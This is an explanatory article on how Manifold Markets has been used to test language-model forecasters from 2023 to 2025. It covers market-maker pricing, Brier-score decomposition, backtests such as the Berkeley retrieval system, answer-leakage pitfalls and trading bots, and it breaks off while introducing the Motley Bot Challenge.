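# Manifold Markets as a test of language-model forecasters, 2023 to 2025

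## How Manifold works and how forecasts are scored

Manifold, or Manifold Markets, is a prediction market website where people bet play money on future events. Users buy shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price of a share can be read as the probability of the event. If a YES share costs 0.30 and pays 1, the price implies a 30% probability.

Anyone can write a question on Manifold or connect a program that reads the prices and places bets. From 2023, researchers and hobbyists used this openness to test how well language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can forecast. They scored models such as GPT-4 on questions that had already closed, ran bots that traded against people, and added open questions to ForecastBench, an ongoing benchmark. How much these tests can show depends on how Manifold's prices are set and how accurate the human crowd already was.

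### Play money and home-made questions

Manifold's currency is mana, written Ṁ. According to the company's FAQ as of April 2026, every new user starts with Ṁ1,000 and can buy more, but nobody can turn mana into cash. The company argues that play money still works because traders compete for prestige and a sense of progression.

The person who creates a question normally also resolves it by ruling the outcome YES, NO or a percentage in between. Moderators overturn rulings in exceptional cases. Only moderators and Manifold's staff can now cancel a question and refund the bets, though in 2022 creators could too, according to Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*. Creators may use their own judgement, as in the FAQ's example, "Will I enjoy participating in the Metaverse in 2023?" No news article settles a question like that, so a forecaster mostly has to guess at the character of the person who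 asked it.

Questions about people's personal goals are common on Manifold, so a random sample will include many of them. In *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* (2026), the pseudonymous Expertium counted resolved yes-or-no questions by topic tag, after excluding the smallest and shortest-lived. US politics had 6,146 questions and AI had 4,215. The tag for 2024 New Year's resolutions had 6,082, while another 1,719 were tagged as personal goals and 1,213 as "nonpredictive".

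### How a bet moves the price

Many Manifold questions have few traders, so a buyer cannot count on finding a seller. Manifold therefore uses a formula, called an automated market maker, to sell YES or NO shares at any time from a pool of both. One YES share and one NO share together always pay exactly Ṁ1, because one of them must win, so the market maker can turn each mana it receives into one share of each kind without risk.

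Suppose the pool holds 100 YES and 100 NO shares. In the simplest version of the formula, the price of YES is the number of NO shares divided by the total, here 50%. A trader now bets Ṁ10 on YES.

1. The market maker turns the Ṁ10 into 10 YES and 10 NO shares and adds them to the pool, which now holds 110 of each.
2. It pays out enough YES shares to bring the product of the two pools back to its starting value, 100 × 100 = 10,000. With 110 NO shares in the pool, 10,000 / 110 ≈ 90.9 YES shares must stay.
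3. The trader receives the rest, 110 − 90.9 ≈ 19.1 YES shares.
4. The new price is 110 / (90.9 + 110) ≈ 54.8%.

The trader has paid about Ṁ0.52 a share, which is between the old price and the new one, and will collect Ṁ19.1 if the answer is YES. *prediction_market*, a third-party code library for Manifold's formula, follows the same steps. Its smallest example starts with 3 YES and 2 NO shares. A bet of Ṁ1 then buys 2 YES shares and moves the price from 40% to 60%.

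Manifold's API documentation gives a slightly more general formula, y^p · n^(1−p) = k, where y and n are the numbers of YES and NO shares in the pool, k is a constant that each trade must preserve, and p is a weight. The 2022 guide describes the same rule as a weighted geometric mean, with the weight equal to the opening probability that the creator chose. At p = 0.5, the square root of y × n stays constant, as in the worked example above. For any weight, the formula implies a YES price of p·n / (p·n + (1−p)·y).

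In its documentation of August or September 2023, Manifold published the data for a joke question about President Biden, with 958.0 YES shares, 199.5 NO shares and p = 0.195. The formula gives 4.80%, which matches the probability in the record. Manifold still used the rule for yes-or-no questions in October 2025, when a user noted in a post on Manifold (2025) that adding shares to an existing pool shifts p.

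A bet moves the price more when the pool is smaller. According to the latest documentation, creating a yes-or-no question costs Ṁ50, all of which goes into the pool. If the pool holds 50 "yes" and 50 "no" shares, a Ṁ10 bet on "yes" would raise the price from 50% to 59%. With 1,000 of each, the same bet would raise it to only 50.5%. When few people are betting on a question, the crowd forecast may therefore reflect little more than the last bettor's opinion.

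Limit orders and trading fees complicate the arithmetic. Manifold fills each bet first from limit orders, which are standing offers by other users to trade at a fixed price, and sends only the remainder to the market maker. Large limit orders can therefore keep the price from moving. In 2022 Manifold also charged a trading fee of 10% × (1 − the new probability) × the bet, which it paid to the question's creator. In the example, the fee would have been about Ṁ0.45.

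### What the API offers an experimenter

In February 2022, Manifold released the first version of its API (application programming interface), a set of commands through which programs can use the site. Programs can read public data without an account. They can list up to 1,000 questions per request, search them by topic or status, and download the bets on any of them. Each bet's record includes its time and the probability before and after it, so a question's list of bets is also its price history. A program with a user's API key can also place bets and limit orders, simulate a bet without placing it, write comments and create questions.

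Manifold also offered its data in bulk. The files dated 8 August 2023 contained 10 MB of questions and 436 MB of bets. A later set, dated 6 July 2024, went back to December 2021.

The conditions changed several times. The general notes in Manifold's *API* (2022) set no limit or fee. Of the three later versions in the table, the first dates from August or September 2023, the second from between July and October 2024, and the most recent from between August 2025 and February 2026.

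| Version | Rate limit | Fee on each API bet | Use of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aug–Sept 2023 | under 10 bets a minute and 100 reads a second | Ṁ0.25 | any purpose |
| July–Oct 2024 | 1,000 requests a minute per IP address | Ṁ0.25 | any purpose |
| Aug 2025–Feb 2026 | 500 requests a minute per IP address | none listed | no training of commercial AI models without a licence |

The latest terms still permit academic research, personal projects and other non-commercial use. The old fee mattered mainly to bots that made many small bets, because it took a quarter of a Ṁ1 stake. On the Ṁ10 bet above, it would have raised the average price per share from about 52.4% to 53.7%, so a bot's estimate had to differ somewhat more from the market's for a trade to be worth making.

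Giving a model a question's recorded closing time can leak the answer in a backtest, a test on past events in which the model must not see later information. Manifold's documentation defines the closing time as the creator's chosen date or the time of resolution, whichever came first. If a question about whether something will happen by December has a recorded closing date in June, the event almost certainly happened in June.

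Researchers also have to choose which questions to use. *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention* (2026), which treats each trade as a noisy report of the trader's belief, draws on resolved yes-or-no questions collected through the API in April 2026. It required at least 30 bettors and a duration of at least a week, and excluded sports, political figures, finance and news-driven topics. A further filter on the number of bets left 76 questions.

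### The Brier score and its two parts

The usual measure of accuracy in this field is the Brier score, which is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for YES, 0 for NO). Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability they state.

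Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events an 80% chance, and six of them happen. Each of the six contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and each of the other four contributes (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The total is 2.80, so the Brier score, which is the average over the ten events, is 0.28. This score is the sum of two parts. The first measures miscalibration and is the square of the gap between the 80% forecast and the 60% frequency, or 0.04. The second, called refinement, is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. It would remain even if the forecaster had said 60% each time, because events with different outcomes would still have been given the same probability.

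The split holds in general. Sort the forecasts into groups that share the same stated probability f, and let o be the share of events in a group that happened. The average of (f − outcome)² within the group is f² − 2fo + o, since an outcome of 0 or 1 equals its own square, and this rearranges to (f − o)² + o(1 − o). Averaging over the groups, weighted by size, gives the miscalibration and refinement of the whole set. (If a group mixes slightly different probabilities, as when an analyst sorts prices into bands ten points wide, the split is only approximate.)

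An informed forecaster differs from a cautious one in refinement, the ability to separate more likely events from less likely ones. A forecaster who gives 60% to each of ten events, six of which happen, is perfectly calibrated. So is one who gives 80% to five of them, of which four happen, and 40% to the other five, of which two happen, but this second forecaster has a better Brier score, 0.20 instead of 0.24. A model can therefore look excellent on a calibration chart even when its forecasts contain very little information about the individual questions.

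Interpreting a Brier score also requires knowing the share of questions that resolve YES, which Expertium put at about 36% on Manifold. Someone who answered 36% to every question would score 0.36 × 0.64 ≈ 0.23, so a model that beats 0.25 on Manifold questions may have learned nothing except that NO is the more common answer. Expertium corrected for this with the Brier skill score, borrowed from weather forecasting. The formula is 1 − Brier / (b(1 − b)), where b is the share of YES outcomes. The skill score is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts that score the same as always answering b.

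### How good a yardstick is the crowd?

Many tests compare a model with Manifold's price, so the accuracy of that price matters. In early 2023 it was less accurate than the crowd forecast on Metaculus, the main alternative, where people state probabilities instead of trading. Nikos Bosse compared the two in *Predictive performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets* (2023), using 64 yes-or-no questions that existed on both sites. Bosse averaged each site's Brier score over the time while both versions of a question were open. Metaculus had the better score, 0.084 to Manifold's 0.107, and was ahead on 48 of the 64 questions.

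The gap is statistically solid for those questions, but it is unclear how far it generalises. All 64 came from an account that copied Metaculus questions to Manifold, and its owner chose them by taste, favouring effective altruism and the war in Ukraine. They were the kind of questions Metaculus users like. Bosse, who disclosed working for Metaculus, also found that far more people had forecast on Metaculus than on Manifold. *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, pointed out that the comparison did not control for this difference and so says little about whether markets as such are worse than polls of forecasters.

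Metaculus also beat Manifold in Astral Codex Ten's forecasting contest for 2023. The person who wrote a Manifold question about the following year's contest attributed this largely to Manifold's small size at the start of 2023, and thought it had become more accurate since. But at one point Manifold's traders gave it only an 18% chance of beating Metaculus in that next contest.

Expertium's August 2026 study is much broader. Expertium had Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, collect Manifold's resolved yes-or-no questions through the API, and then compared prices with outcomes. On average, prices were about 8 percentage points too high three days after a question opened, about 6 points too high halfway through its life, and about 1 point too high three days before it resolved.

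A uniform 8-point lean would add only 0.08² = 0.0064 to the Brier score. The skill scores by topic suggest that the larger weakness of young markets is refinement.

| Topic tag | Questions | Share YES | Skill, 3 days after opening | Skill, 3 days before resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US politics | 6,146 | 36% | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| AI | 4,215 | 32% | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| Personal goals | 1,719 | 46% | 0.06 | 0.43 |
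| New Year's resolutions 2024 | 6,082 | 16% | −0.28 | 0.75 |

For AI questions, these figures correspond to a Brier score of about 0.18 shortly after opening and 0.08 shortly before resolution. Matching the Manifold crowd is therefore much harder shortly before resolution, and a test result means little unless the reader knows when the experimenter recorded the price. Accuracy also improved as trading volume rose from Ṁ100 to Ṁ10,000, with most of the gain in the first Ṁ1,000, but did not improve further above Ṁ10,000.

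Expertium calculated these numbers after dropping questions that lasted less than seven days or drew fewer than three traders. A commenter objected that nobody could have known either fact when the early prices were recorded. Expertium conceded that this was look-ahead bias, which could well have produced part of the early lean. A question about whether something will happen by a deadline usually resolves early only if the answer is YES, so dropping short-lived questions removes quick YES outcomes and makes the remaining prices look too high. Expertium tried to filter by the planned closing date instead, but found that Manifold overwrites it when a question resolves early. The 8-point figure is best treated as provisional, since Expertium then announced that the post would go back to being a draft.

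Other evidence is more favorable to Manifold. Calibration City, a website that its developer described on the funding platform Manifund, gathers more than 130,000 questions from Manifold, Metaculus and the real-money exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket. A commenter in *Look at this calibration s-curve from calibration.city* reported that Manifold's prices at the midpoint of each question were almost perfectly calibrated on that site, whereas Expertium had found a 6-point excess. But the midpoint depends on when a question resolved, so this check also has the look-ahead problem.

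Real-money markets are not necessarily a reliable benchmark. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), a study of Kalshi and Polymarket, found that calibration there varies with the topic, the time left and the size of trades, and that prices on political questions are often too close to 50%. In a question on Manifold, a student planning a thesis on real and play money proposed a more direct test, comparing at least 150 pairs of Polymarket and Manifold questions with identical resolution criteria, probably scored on their prices a week before resolution. Manifold traders put the chance that Polymarket would prove significantly more accurate at 44%. Pairing removes differences between the questions, but the date a week before resolution is again known only after a question resolves. The surest way to avoid this problem is to choose open questions on a set day, record their prices that day, and wait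 for them to resolve.

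## Tests on resolved questions, 2023 to early 2024

In November 2023, the pseudonymous blogger dynomight (2023), in *Are language models good at making predictions?*, gave GPT-4 the text of 5,000 Manifold questions. All had resolved after 1 January 2022, which dynomight treated as the model's knowledge cut-off, the date when its training data should end. The prompt told GPT-4 to answer as an expert superforecaster, someone with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments. GPT-4 had to give a probability for every question without news articles or search.

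GPT-4 was overconfident. Events that it gave a 20% chance happened 35 to 40% of the time, and events that it gave 80% happened only 60 to 75% of the time. If 37.5% of the "20%" events happened, those forecasts had a Brier score of (0.2 − 0.375)² + 0.375 × 0.625 ≈ 0.265, which is worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. The forecasts were still somewhat informative, since events GPT-4 rated likely happened more often than those it rated unlikely. A commenter estimated from the charts that the overall Brier score was barely below 0.25.

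The choice of questions explains part of this. The sample included "stonk", "test question" and "Will I make it to a NYC airport by 2pm on Saturday, the 24th?", all of which GPT-4 reasonably put at 50%. Its calibration was good on sports and very poor on personal questions, although the charts by category are noisy because each bin averages only about 16 questions. Dynomight also tried only one prompt and did not compare GPT-4 with the market price, so the results do not show whether GPT-4 forecast poorly or the questions were unpredictable.

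Another commenter asked whether GPT-4 might have known some of the answers, because it occasionally seemed to know about events after its cut-off. Dynomight had no way to check, but argued that leaked answers should mainly improve refinement, whereas GPT-4's advantage on politics over science was mostly in calibration. A third commenter cited a live Metaculus tournament, which avoids this problem. GPT-4 averaged a Brier score of 0.20 on 23 questions in that tournament between July and October 2023, compared with 0.07 for the human forecasters.

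### A system that reads the news

In February 2024, four researchers at UC Berkeley described a system that searches for news articles, reasons about them and combines several forecasts (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*). They backtested it on resolved questions.

The researchers began with 48,754 questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket, Good Judgment Open and INFER, about half of them from Manifold. GPT-3.5 flagged personal and ill-defined questions, such as "Will I finish my homework tonight?", and the researchers removed those it missed, along with Manifold and Polymarket questions with little activity. They split multiple-choice questions into several yes-or-no questions and discarded all other types. They also discarded any question that was open on 1 June 2023, so that all training and validation questions had resolved before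 that date and all test questions opened after it. This left 5,516 questions: 3,762 for training, 840 for validation (choosing prompts and settings) and 914 for the final test.

The system forecast each question on up to five retrieval dates and could use only articles published by each date. For a question planned to stay open for L days, the k-th date falls (L − 1)^(k/5) days after opening. For a 70-day question, the dates are about 2, 5, 13, 30 and 69 days after opening. Halawi and colleagues dropped the dates that fell after a question had resolved and kept the other 86%.

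Spacing the forecast dates between a question's opening and its resolution would have given every question five forecasts, but it would also have leaked information about the answers. For a question about whether something will happen within 70 days, all five dates would fall in the first ten days if it happened on day 10, but would extend to the deadline if it never happened. The prompt states both the current date and the closing date, so the gap between them would hint at the answer. The researchers did use resolution dates when choosing some of their settings, forecasting validation questions halfway between opening and resolution. That probably did little harm, because the final test used dates that didn't depend on when questions resolved.

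On each retrieval date, the system worked as follows.

1. GPT-4 wrote search queries, some directly from the question and some after breaking it into sub-questions. For an election, the sub-questions might cover campaign finances and the economy as well as polls.
2. Two news services, NewsCatcher and Google News, returned up to ten articles per query.
3. GPT-3.5 rated each article's relevance from 1 to 6 after reading the title and first 250 words. The system discarded articles rated 3 or lower, and GPT-3.5 summarised the rest in up to 100 words.
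4. Two versions of GPT-4 read the 15 most relevant summaries and made three forecasts each.
5. The system combined the six forecasts into one.

The first version of GPT-4 was an ordinary one that followed detailed instructions. The best prompt instructed it to rephrase the question, list reasons for NO and for YES, rate their strength and state an initial probability. It was then to consider whether it was too confident or not confident enough, and how often such events happen, before giving a final answer. The researchers used this prompt and the next two best for the first three forecasts.

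The other three came from a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had fine-tuned, meaning trained further on selected examples. They generated 73,632 pieces of reasoning about the training questions and kept those whose forecasts beat the crowd's and were within 15 percentage points of it. They set the training target halfway between each remaining forecast and the crowd's.

Suppose the crowd said 60% and the answer was YES. A forecast of 70% would stay in the training set, with 65% as its target. The filter would remove a forecast of 90% because it was too far from the crowd's, even though its Brier score would be better. Without that limit, training would have rewarded bold guesses that happened to be right. In all, 13,253 examples passed the filter, and the budget allowed training on the latest 6,000.

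Halawi and colleagues combined the six forecasts using their own version of a trimmed mean, which halves the weight of the forecast furthest from the median and divides the removed weight among the other five. On the validation questions this scored 0.1649, compared with 0.1656 for a plain average and 0.1676 for single forecasts, so the choice of method made little difference.

### Accuracy on Manifold and elsewhere

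The system's Brier score on the test questions was 0.179, against 0.149 for the crowd. The best of 14 models working without news, a November 2023 version of GPT-4, scored 0.208. Most of the others scored around 0.25 or worse. In the later conference version of the paper, Halawi and colleagues added a simple baseline of answering every question with 37%, the overall share of YES outcomes, which would have scored 0.234. GPT-4 without news beat that baseline slightly, by 0.026, and the full system beat it by about twice as much.

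These results are for 2023 models. Two years later, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* reported that the newest models scored nominally better than the human crowd but still worse than a group of experts.

| Platform | Test questions | System | Crowd | System minus crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 275 | 0.134 | 0.104 | 0.030 |
| Good Judgment Open | 38 | 0.193 | 0.157 | 0.036 |
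| INFER | 4 | 0.247 | 0.310 | −0.063 |
| Polymarket | 300 | 0.172 | 0.127 | 0.045 |
| Manifold | 297 | 0.219 | 0.200 | 0.019 |
| All | 914 | 0.179 | 0.149 | 0.030 |

Leaving aside INFER's four questions, the system came closest to matching the crowd's accuracy on Manifold. It did worse there than on Metaculus, Polymarket or Good Judgment Open, but the gap was small because the crowd also did badly.

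One possible reason is that the Manifold questions were harder, since an expert and a novice will both score about 0.25 on a question that is close to a coin toss. Another is that Manifold's traders were weaker forecasters, which made them easier to match. To separate these explanations, we would need to compare the two sites on the same questions. Nikos Bosse did this for 64 pairs and found Manifold only 0.023 behind Metaculus, whereas the two crowds in this table are 0.096 apart. If Bosse's figure carries over, most of the difference comes from the questions, though his pairs were all Metaculus-style questions and may understate how weak Manifold's crowd was on its own.

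The filtering may also have left an unusually hard set. Manifold's crowd scored 0.155 on the unfiltered yes-or-no questions, compared with 0.200 on the test questions, while Metaculus's crowd went the other way, from 0.130 to 0.104. (The two sets of figures average over different moments in a question's life, so this is only suggestive.)

Halawi and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed.

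| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.179 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4 only | 0.182 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 only | 0.183 |
| Ordinary GPT-4, with news | 0.186 |
| Ordinary GPT-4, without news | 0.206 |

Giving the model news to read accounts for 0.020 of the 0.029 improvement over the best unaided model, fine-tuning for 0.007, and better prompts for 0.002. Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 came close to fine-tuned GPT-4, although GPT-3.5 is a much weaker model.

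### Hedging when the crowd is sure

The full system was well calibrated, unlike GPT-4 in dynomight's test, and its calibration error was mostly underconfidence. Events it put near 0% happened less often than it forecast, and events it put near 100% happened more often. It rarely gave very low probabilities, and it did worst relative to the crowd when the crowd was nearly certain. On validation questions where the crowd was within 5 points of 0% or 100%, its Brier score was 0.04 worse than the crowd's.

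One test question asked whether the US politician Kevin McCarthy would resign from the House by 30 November 2023. On the last day, the system had articles reporting that McCarthy had announced nothing. The crowd's forecast had dropped to 1%, but one of the fine-tuned model's forecasts was still 20%. That forecast received a Brier score of 0.04, worse than the crowd's 0.0001. A bot that traded on such estimates would repeatedly bet against prices that were nearly always right.

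Halawi and colleagues suspected that safety training had taught the models to hedge, but did not test this. Their fine-tuning filter, which selected forecasts that beat the crowd, may also have contributed to the hedging. When the crowd's forecast is 1% and the answer is NO, only a forecast below 1% beats it, so the training set probably contained few correct, near-certain forecasts.

The system could also be overconfident. The fine-tuned model gave a 95% probability that *Barbie* would earn at least twice as much as *Oppenheimer* on their opening weekend, treating box-office projections as results. The crowd's forecast was 73%, and the question resolved NO.

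### Beating the crowd on selected questions

Human forecasters can choose which questions to answer, so Halawi and colleagues also tested the system on a selected set of forecasts. They used its strengths on the validation questions to set three conditions: the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, the forecast was made on one of the first three dates, and the search had found at least five relevant articles. On the 22% of test forecasts that met all three, the system scored 0.240 and the crowd 0.247.

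That result is weaker than it sounds. The first condition removes every case in which the crowd was confident. A well-calibrated crowd that stays between 30% and 70% cannot score better than 0.21, and always saying 50% would score 0.25, so both competitors were close to guessing. The lead of 0.007 is also only about one and a half standard errors, and the researchers note that their standard errors are probably too small because they treated repeated forecasts as independent.

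Much of the system's apparent strength under the separate conditions did not carry over to new questions. Where the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, the system's lead shrank from 0.047 on the validation set (0.199 against the crowd's 0.246) to 0.002 on the test set (0.238 against 0.240). On early dates, the system beat the crowd in validation but did worse in the test, scoring 0.186 against 0.162. Choosing the conditions on one set and testing them on another was good practice, because it exposed these declines.

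### Averaging the system with the crowd

Halawi and colleagues' system was less accurate than the crowd, but averaging the two forecasts improved the crowd's score from 0.149 to 0.146. The average gave the crowd four times the weight of the system, a ratio they had chosen on the validation questions.

Averaging helps when two forecasters make different mistakes. If the crowd has weight w, the Brier score of the average is

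w × (crowd's score) + (1 − w) × (system's score) − w(1 − w) × D,

where D is the mean squared difference between the two forecasts. With w = 0.8, the first two terms come to 0.8 × 0.149 + 0.2 × 0.179 = 0.155. The actual score was 0.146, so the last term must be about 0.009, which makes D about 0.056. The system and the crowd therefore typically disagreed by about 24 percentage points, the square root of D. They had to disagree by a good deal, because otherwise adding a weaker forecaster would have made the crowd worse.

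The improvement of 0.003 is only about the size of the standard error on either score. But the average also beat both the system and the crowd under each of the three conditions, and when all three held. The news articles seem to have been essential, because when the researchers averaged the crowd with GPT-4 working without them, the score was 0.150, no better than the crowd alone.

### Could the answers have leaked?

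Paleka, Goel and colleagues argued in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) that backtests unfairly help a model in several ways. Their objections apply more to one of these two studies than to the other.

Including only resolved questions in a dataset can reveal some of the answers. The Berkeley dataset contained "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?", which could have resolved by January 2024 only if the answer was YES. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the dataset had this problem. Even if leakage had improved the score on all of those questions from 0.25 to a perfect 0, the average would have improved by only about 0.01. That is too small to change the main result, but larger than the system's 0.007 lead on selected questions. The prompts did not indicate that the events were in the past, though the fine-tuned model could have learned the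 pattern from training questions with the same flaw.

Search engines also do not reliably exclude later information when results are limited by date. Publishers update pages without changing their dates, and modern engines rank old articles using later data. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020 and got pages about US politics, an association that only makes sense after the 2021 attack on the Capitol. Halawi and colleagues reduced the risk by using news services and checking the dates of linked pages, but one of those services was Google News, and most of their improvement came from news. Nobody has measured how much of that improvement came from leaked information. Dynomight's test avoided this problem because GPT-4 could not search.

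A follow-up was more exposed to leaks of later information. Hsieh, Fu and Chen (2024), in *Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting*, collected 201 Manifold questions on 15 April 2024 that were due to resolve within two weeks, and recorded the prices that day. The crowd scored 0.172, a rerun of the Berkeley system with the newer GPT-4o scored 0.177, and their own system scored 0.169. Recording prices on a set day was an improvement, but OpenAI released GPT-4o in May, after the questions were due to resolve, so the models' forecasts still relied on a date limit in Google's search to exclude later information. A lead of 0.003 on 201 questions is also too small to show that their system was better than the crowd.

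Knowledge cut-offs are another weak point, and dynomight's test relied on the stated date alone. The newest model in the Berkeley system had an official cut-off of April 2023, about a month before the first test questions opened. However, the conference version of Halawi and colleagues' paper gives April in one place and December in another, and a December cut-off would put most of the test period inside the training data. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the cut-off and point out that only a model's release date is a strict limit, which for the Berkeley system's newest model was November 2023.

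The Berkeley researchers asked their models about 20 major events from June to September 2023 and found no sign that the models had learned the answers. That is reassuring, but direct questions can fail to reveal what a model has learned. For example, GPT-4o at first denied knowing of any meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cut-off was November 2023, it gave the correct date, although they could not rule out that it had guessed from earlier news of the planned meeting.

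A later claim of superhuman forecasting may have resulted partly from a mistake about GPT-4o's knowledge cut-off. The developers assumed a cut-off of October 2023, but the model could name the Speaker of the House elected late that month, according to a re-test quoted in *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a LessWrong discussion. On 324 questions that opened after November 2023, their system scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141 (lower is better). One commenter wanted someone else to check the re-test before trusting it.

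A model might also match the crowd by copying it, if market prices appear in its training data or search results. Copying probably had little effect on the Berkeley test, since a system that copied the crowd would not have differed from it by 24 points.

The objection about skewed questions applies most clearly to dynomight's unfiltered sample, but filtering has a drawback too. Paleka and colleagues found that dropping unpopular questions also removes many reasonable ones, especially those that resolve quickly. In the second half of 2024, more than half of the Manifold questions that resolved each month had fewer than 12 forecasters. The Berkeley results therefore describe Manifold's busier questions.

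Paleka and colleagues concede that they have no proof that these flaws inflated anyone's results. But most of the flaws would make the model look more accurate than it is, and the crowd made its forecasts before the events. The finding that the Berkeley system trailed the crowd is therefore fairly safe, but the system's narrow win on selected questions could be due to the flaws. Paleka and colleagues would ideally collect forecasts before the events happen, as ForecastBench later did. For a finished system, they recommend trading live on a prediction market for profit.

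## Language-model bots that traded on Manifold

By February 2024 Manifold had a league just for bots, and many of them were making large profits, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024). Most followed fixed rules, such as buying whenever a price fell low enough, which can make money without forecasting anything. Bots that bet on a language model's own forecast were newer, and only their results are evidence of how well the models forecast.

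### Bots that follow rules

Several rule-based bots appear in a beginner's guide by the user blackdiamand, *Create The World's Simplest Trading Bot, For Free!* Botlab bet against new and unprofitable users, and an older version relied mostly on mean reversion, the tendency of a price that has jumped to move back. Ithaca copied other people's trades. Yuna copied live odds from sports bookmakers. One trader, annoyed by this, demanded that question creators be able to keep bots out.

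The guide's bot does arbitrage, which means profiting from a price difference between two questions that must have the same answer. It watches two questions about whether Joe Biden would win the 2024 election and bets when their prices differ by more than 2 points. If the prices are 40% and 45%, a YES share in the first costs Ṁ0.40 and a NO share in the second costs Ṁ0.55, so the pair costs Ṁ0.95 and pays Ṁ1 whoever wins. But the bot can still lose money, because it stakes Ṁ10 on each side instead of buying equal numbers of shares. At these prices it would get 25 YES shares and about 18 NO shares, so it would gain Ṁ5 if Biden won and lose about Ṁ2 otherwise.

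*Prediction Market Thoughts part 3*, a trader's post on Manifold, suggests that a language model could also help with arbitrage by finding matches among the site's busiest questions. Profits from this would show that the model reads carefully, but not that it can forecast.

### Betting on a model's forecast

A forecasting bot repeats a simple loop.

1. It reads a question and its resolution criteria through the API, and may search for news.
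2. It asks the language model for a probability.
3. It compares that probability with the market price.
4. It buys YES if the model's probability is higher by some minimum gap, buys NO if it is lower by that gap, and otherwise does nothing.

If the price is q, Ṁ1 buys about 1/q YES shares. If the true probability is p, the average profit is p/q − 1, so buying at 50% when the true probability is 60% earns 20% on average. The bot doesn't know p, so it uses the model's forecast in its place and bets when the forecast is far from the price, whether the gap is an opportunity or a mistake by the model.

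An early bot used GPT-4 to read question descriptions and trade automatically. A contest organiser on Manifold said it was not consistently profitable as of January 2024, but gave no figures.

### Humans vs. Bots

In early 2024 a tournament on Manifold called Humans vs. Bots offered Ṁ250,000 in prizes, worth about $2,500, for betting on world events of that year. The bots included Nermit, which used forecasts from FutureSearch, a start-up run by former staff of Metaculus. FutureSearch's system identifies the class of past events a question belongs to, estimates how often such events happened, and adjusts the estimate up or down if recent news warrants it.

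In February, Astral Codex Ten reported that all the bots seemed to be making small profits, with one labelled GPT in the lead. Few questions about 2024 could have resolved by then, so these were mostly paper profits. A FutureSearch employee explained in the comments that the value of the bots' portfolios had changed when human traders began betting on the same questions. The employee also said FutureSearch's bots had no portfolio strategy. About once a week they made a new Ṁ5 bet on every question and posted their probability each time.

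Those comments make it possible to check some of the bets. In Manifold's market *Will Russia conduct a nuclear test in 2024?*, the bots bought YES 21 times at 7 or 8%, with forecasts of 10 to 40%. Russia did not conduct a test. The bots also bought YES 23 times in *Will the BRICS countries announce a university-ranking system at their summit*, and were right. They were mostly wrong in *Will the global consumption of renewable energy increase by at least 10%*. The profits in the table assume that the bots held their shares until resolution, and ignore fees and the effect of each bet on the price.

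| Question | Average bot forecast | Price | Outcome | Bots' Brier score | Price's Brier score | Bots' profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian nuclear test | 24% | 7–8% | NO | 0.07 | 0.01 | −Ṁ105 |
| BRICS university ranking | 74% | 22–34% | YES | 0.08 | 0.52 | about +Ṁ300 |
| Renewable energy up 10% | 83% | 66–74% | NO | 0.70 | 0.51 | about −Ṁ77 |

The bots bet the wrong way on two of the three questions but still made about Ṁ120, because a low-priced share pays several times its price when it wins. One question was also very close, with renewable generation rising by about 9.5%, just short of the threshold. The person who resolved it had to use generation because the named source did not show consumption clearly. Three questions are far too few to judge the bots, and making 20 similar bets on each adds almost no information.

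No final standings seem to be available. On the nuclear question, someone asked whether the bots had stopped trading and got no reply, and another trader had tried to reach FutureSearch's founder without success. The renewable energy question resolved very late, when someone returned to the tournament for "data analysis", but no results appear to be public.

### FutureSearch's estimate of its own accuracy

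FutureSearch also claimed that its system was more accurate than most human forecasters, though this claim did not come from the tournament. The company called the results very preliminary and gave two caveats, which Astral Codex Ten published.

FutureSearch had scored its forecasts against current crowd forecasts instead of waiting for the outcomes. It treated the crowd's probability c as the true chance of the event. Under that assumption, a forecast f has an expected Brier score of (f − c)² + c(1 − c).

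If the crowd forecasts 10% and the system forecasts 20%, the expected score is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. FutureSearch compared such scores with Metaculus users' past scores when the crowd forecast was similar. The crowd's own forecast gets the best possible score on this measure, so any disagreement with the crowd worsens the system's score. The measure would have penalised the bots heavily for their BRICS forecasts, which turned out to be right. It also cannot show that a system has information the crowd lacks.

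The second caveat was that the sample was small, because FutureSearch had found only 55 suitable geopolitical questions with large crowds across six forecasting platforms. One reason for the tournament was to double that number.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/11/24* (2024) described the claimed performance as equal to that of a forecaster at the 98th percentile, and called the method "slightly suspicious". The blog's author also tried the system on a few questions. It gave a 35% chance that Próspera, a new special economic zone in Honduras, would have 10,000 residents by 2026, while the author would have said about 5%. When FutureSearch asked for the number of residents instead, the system estimated 600, with an 80% range of 100 to 2,000. The two answers are hard to reconcile, which suggests that the system's forecasts depended a good deal on how questions were worded.

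### The Motley Bot Challenge

A cleaner test came in December 2024 with the Motley Bot Challenge, named for the variety of questions that bots would face. The Manifold user CDBiddulph had announced it about a year earlier. Under the rules posted on Manifold, a script would choose 1,000 random yes-or-no questions due to close around the end of the year. For each question, a bot could bet Ṁ1 on YES, bet Ṁ1 on NO or not bet. It had to place all its bets at once on 1 December, so it could not wait for a good price.

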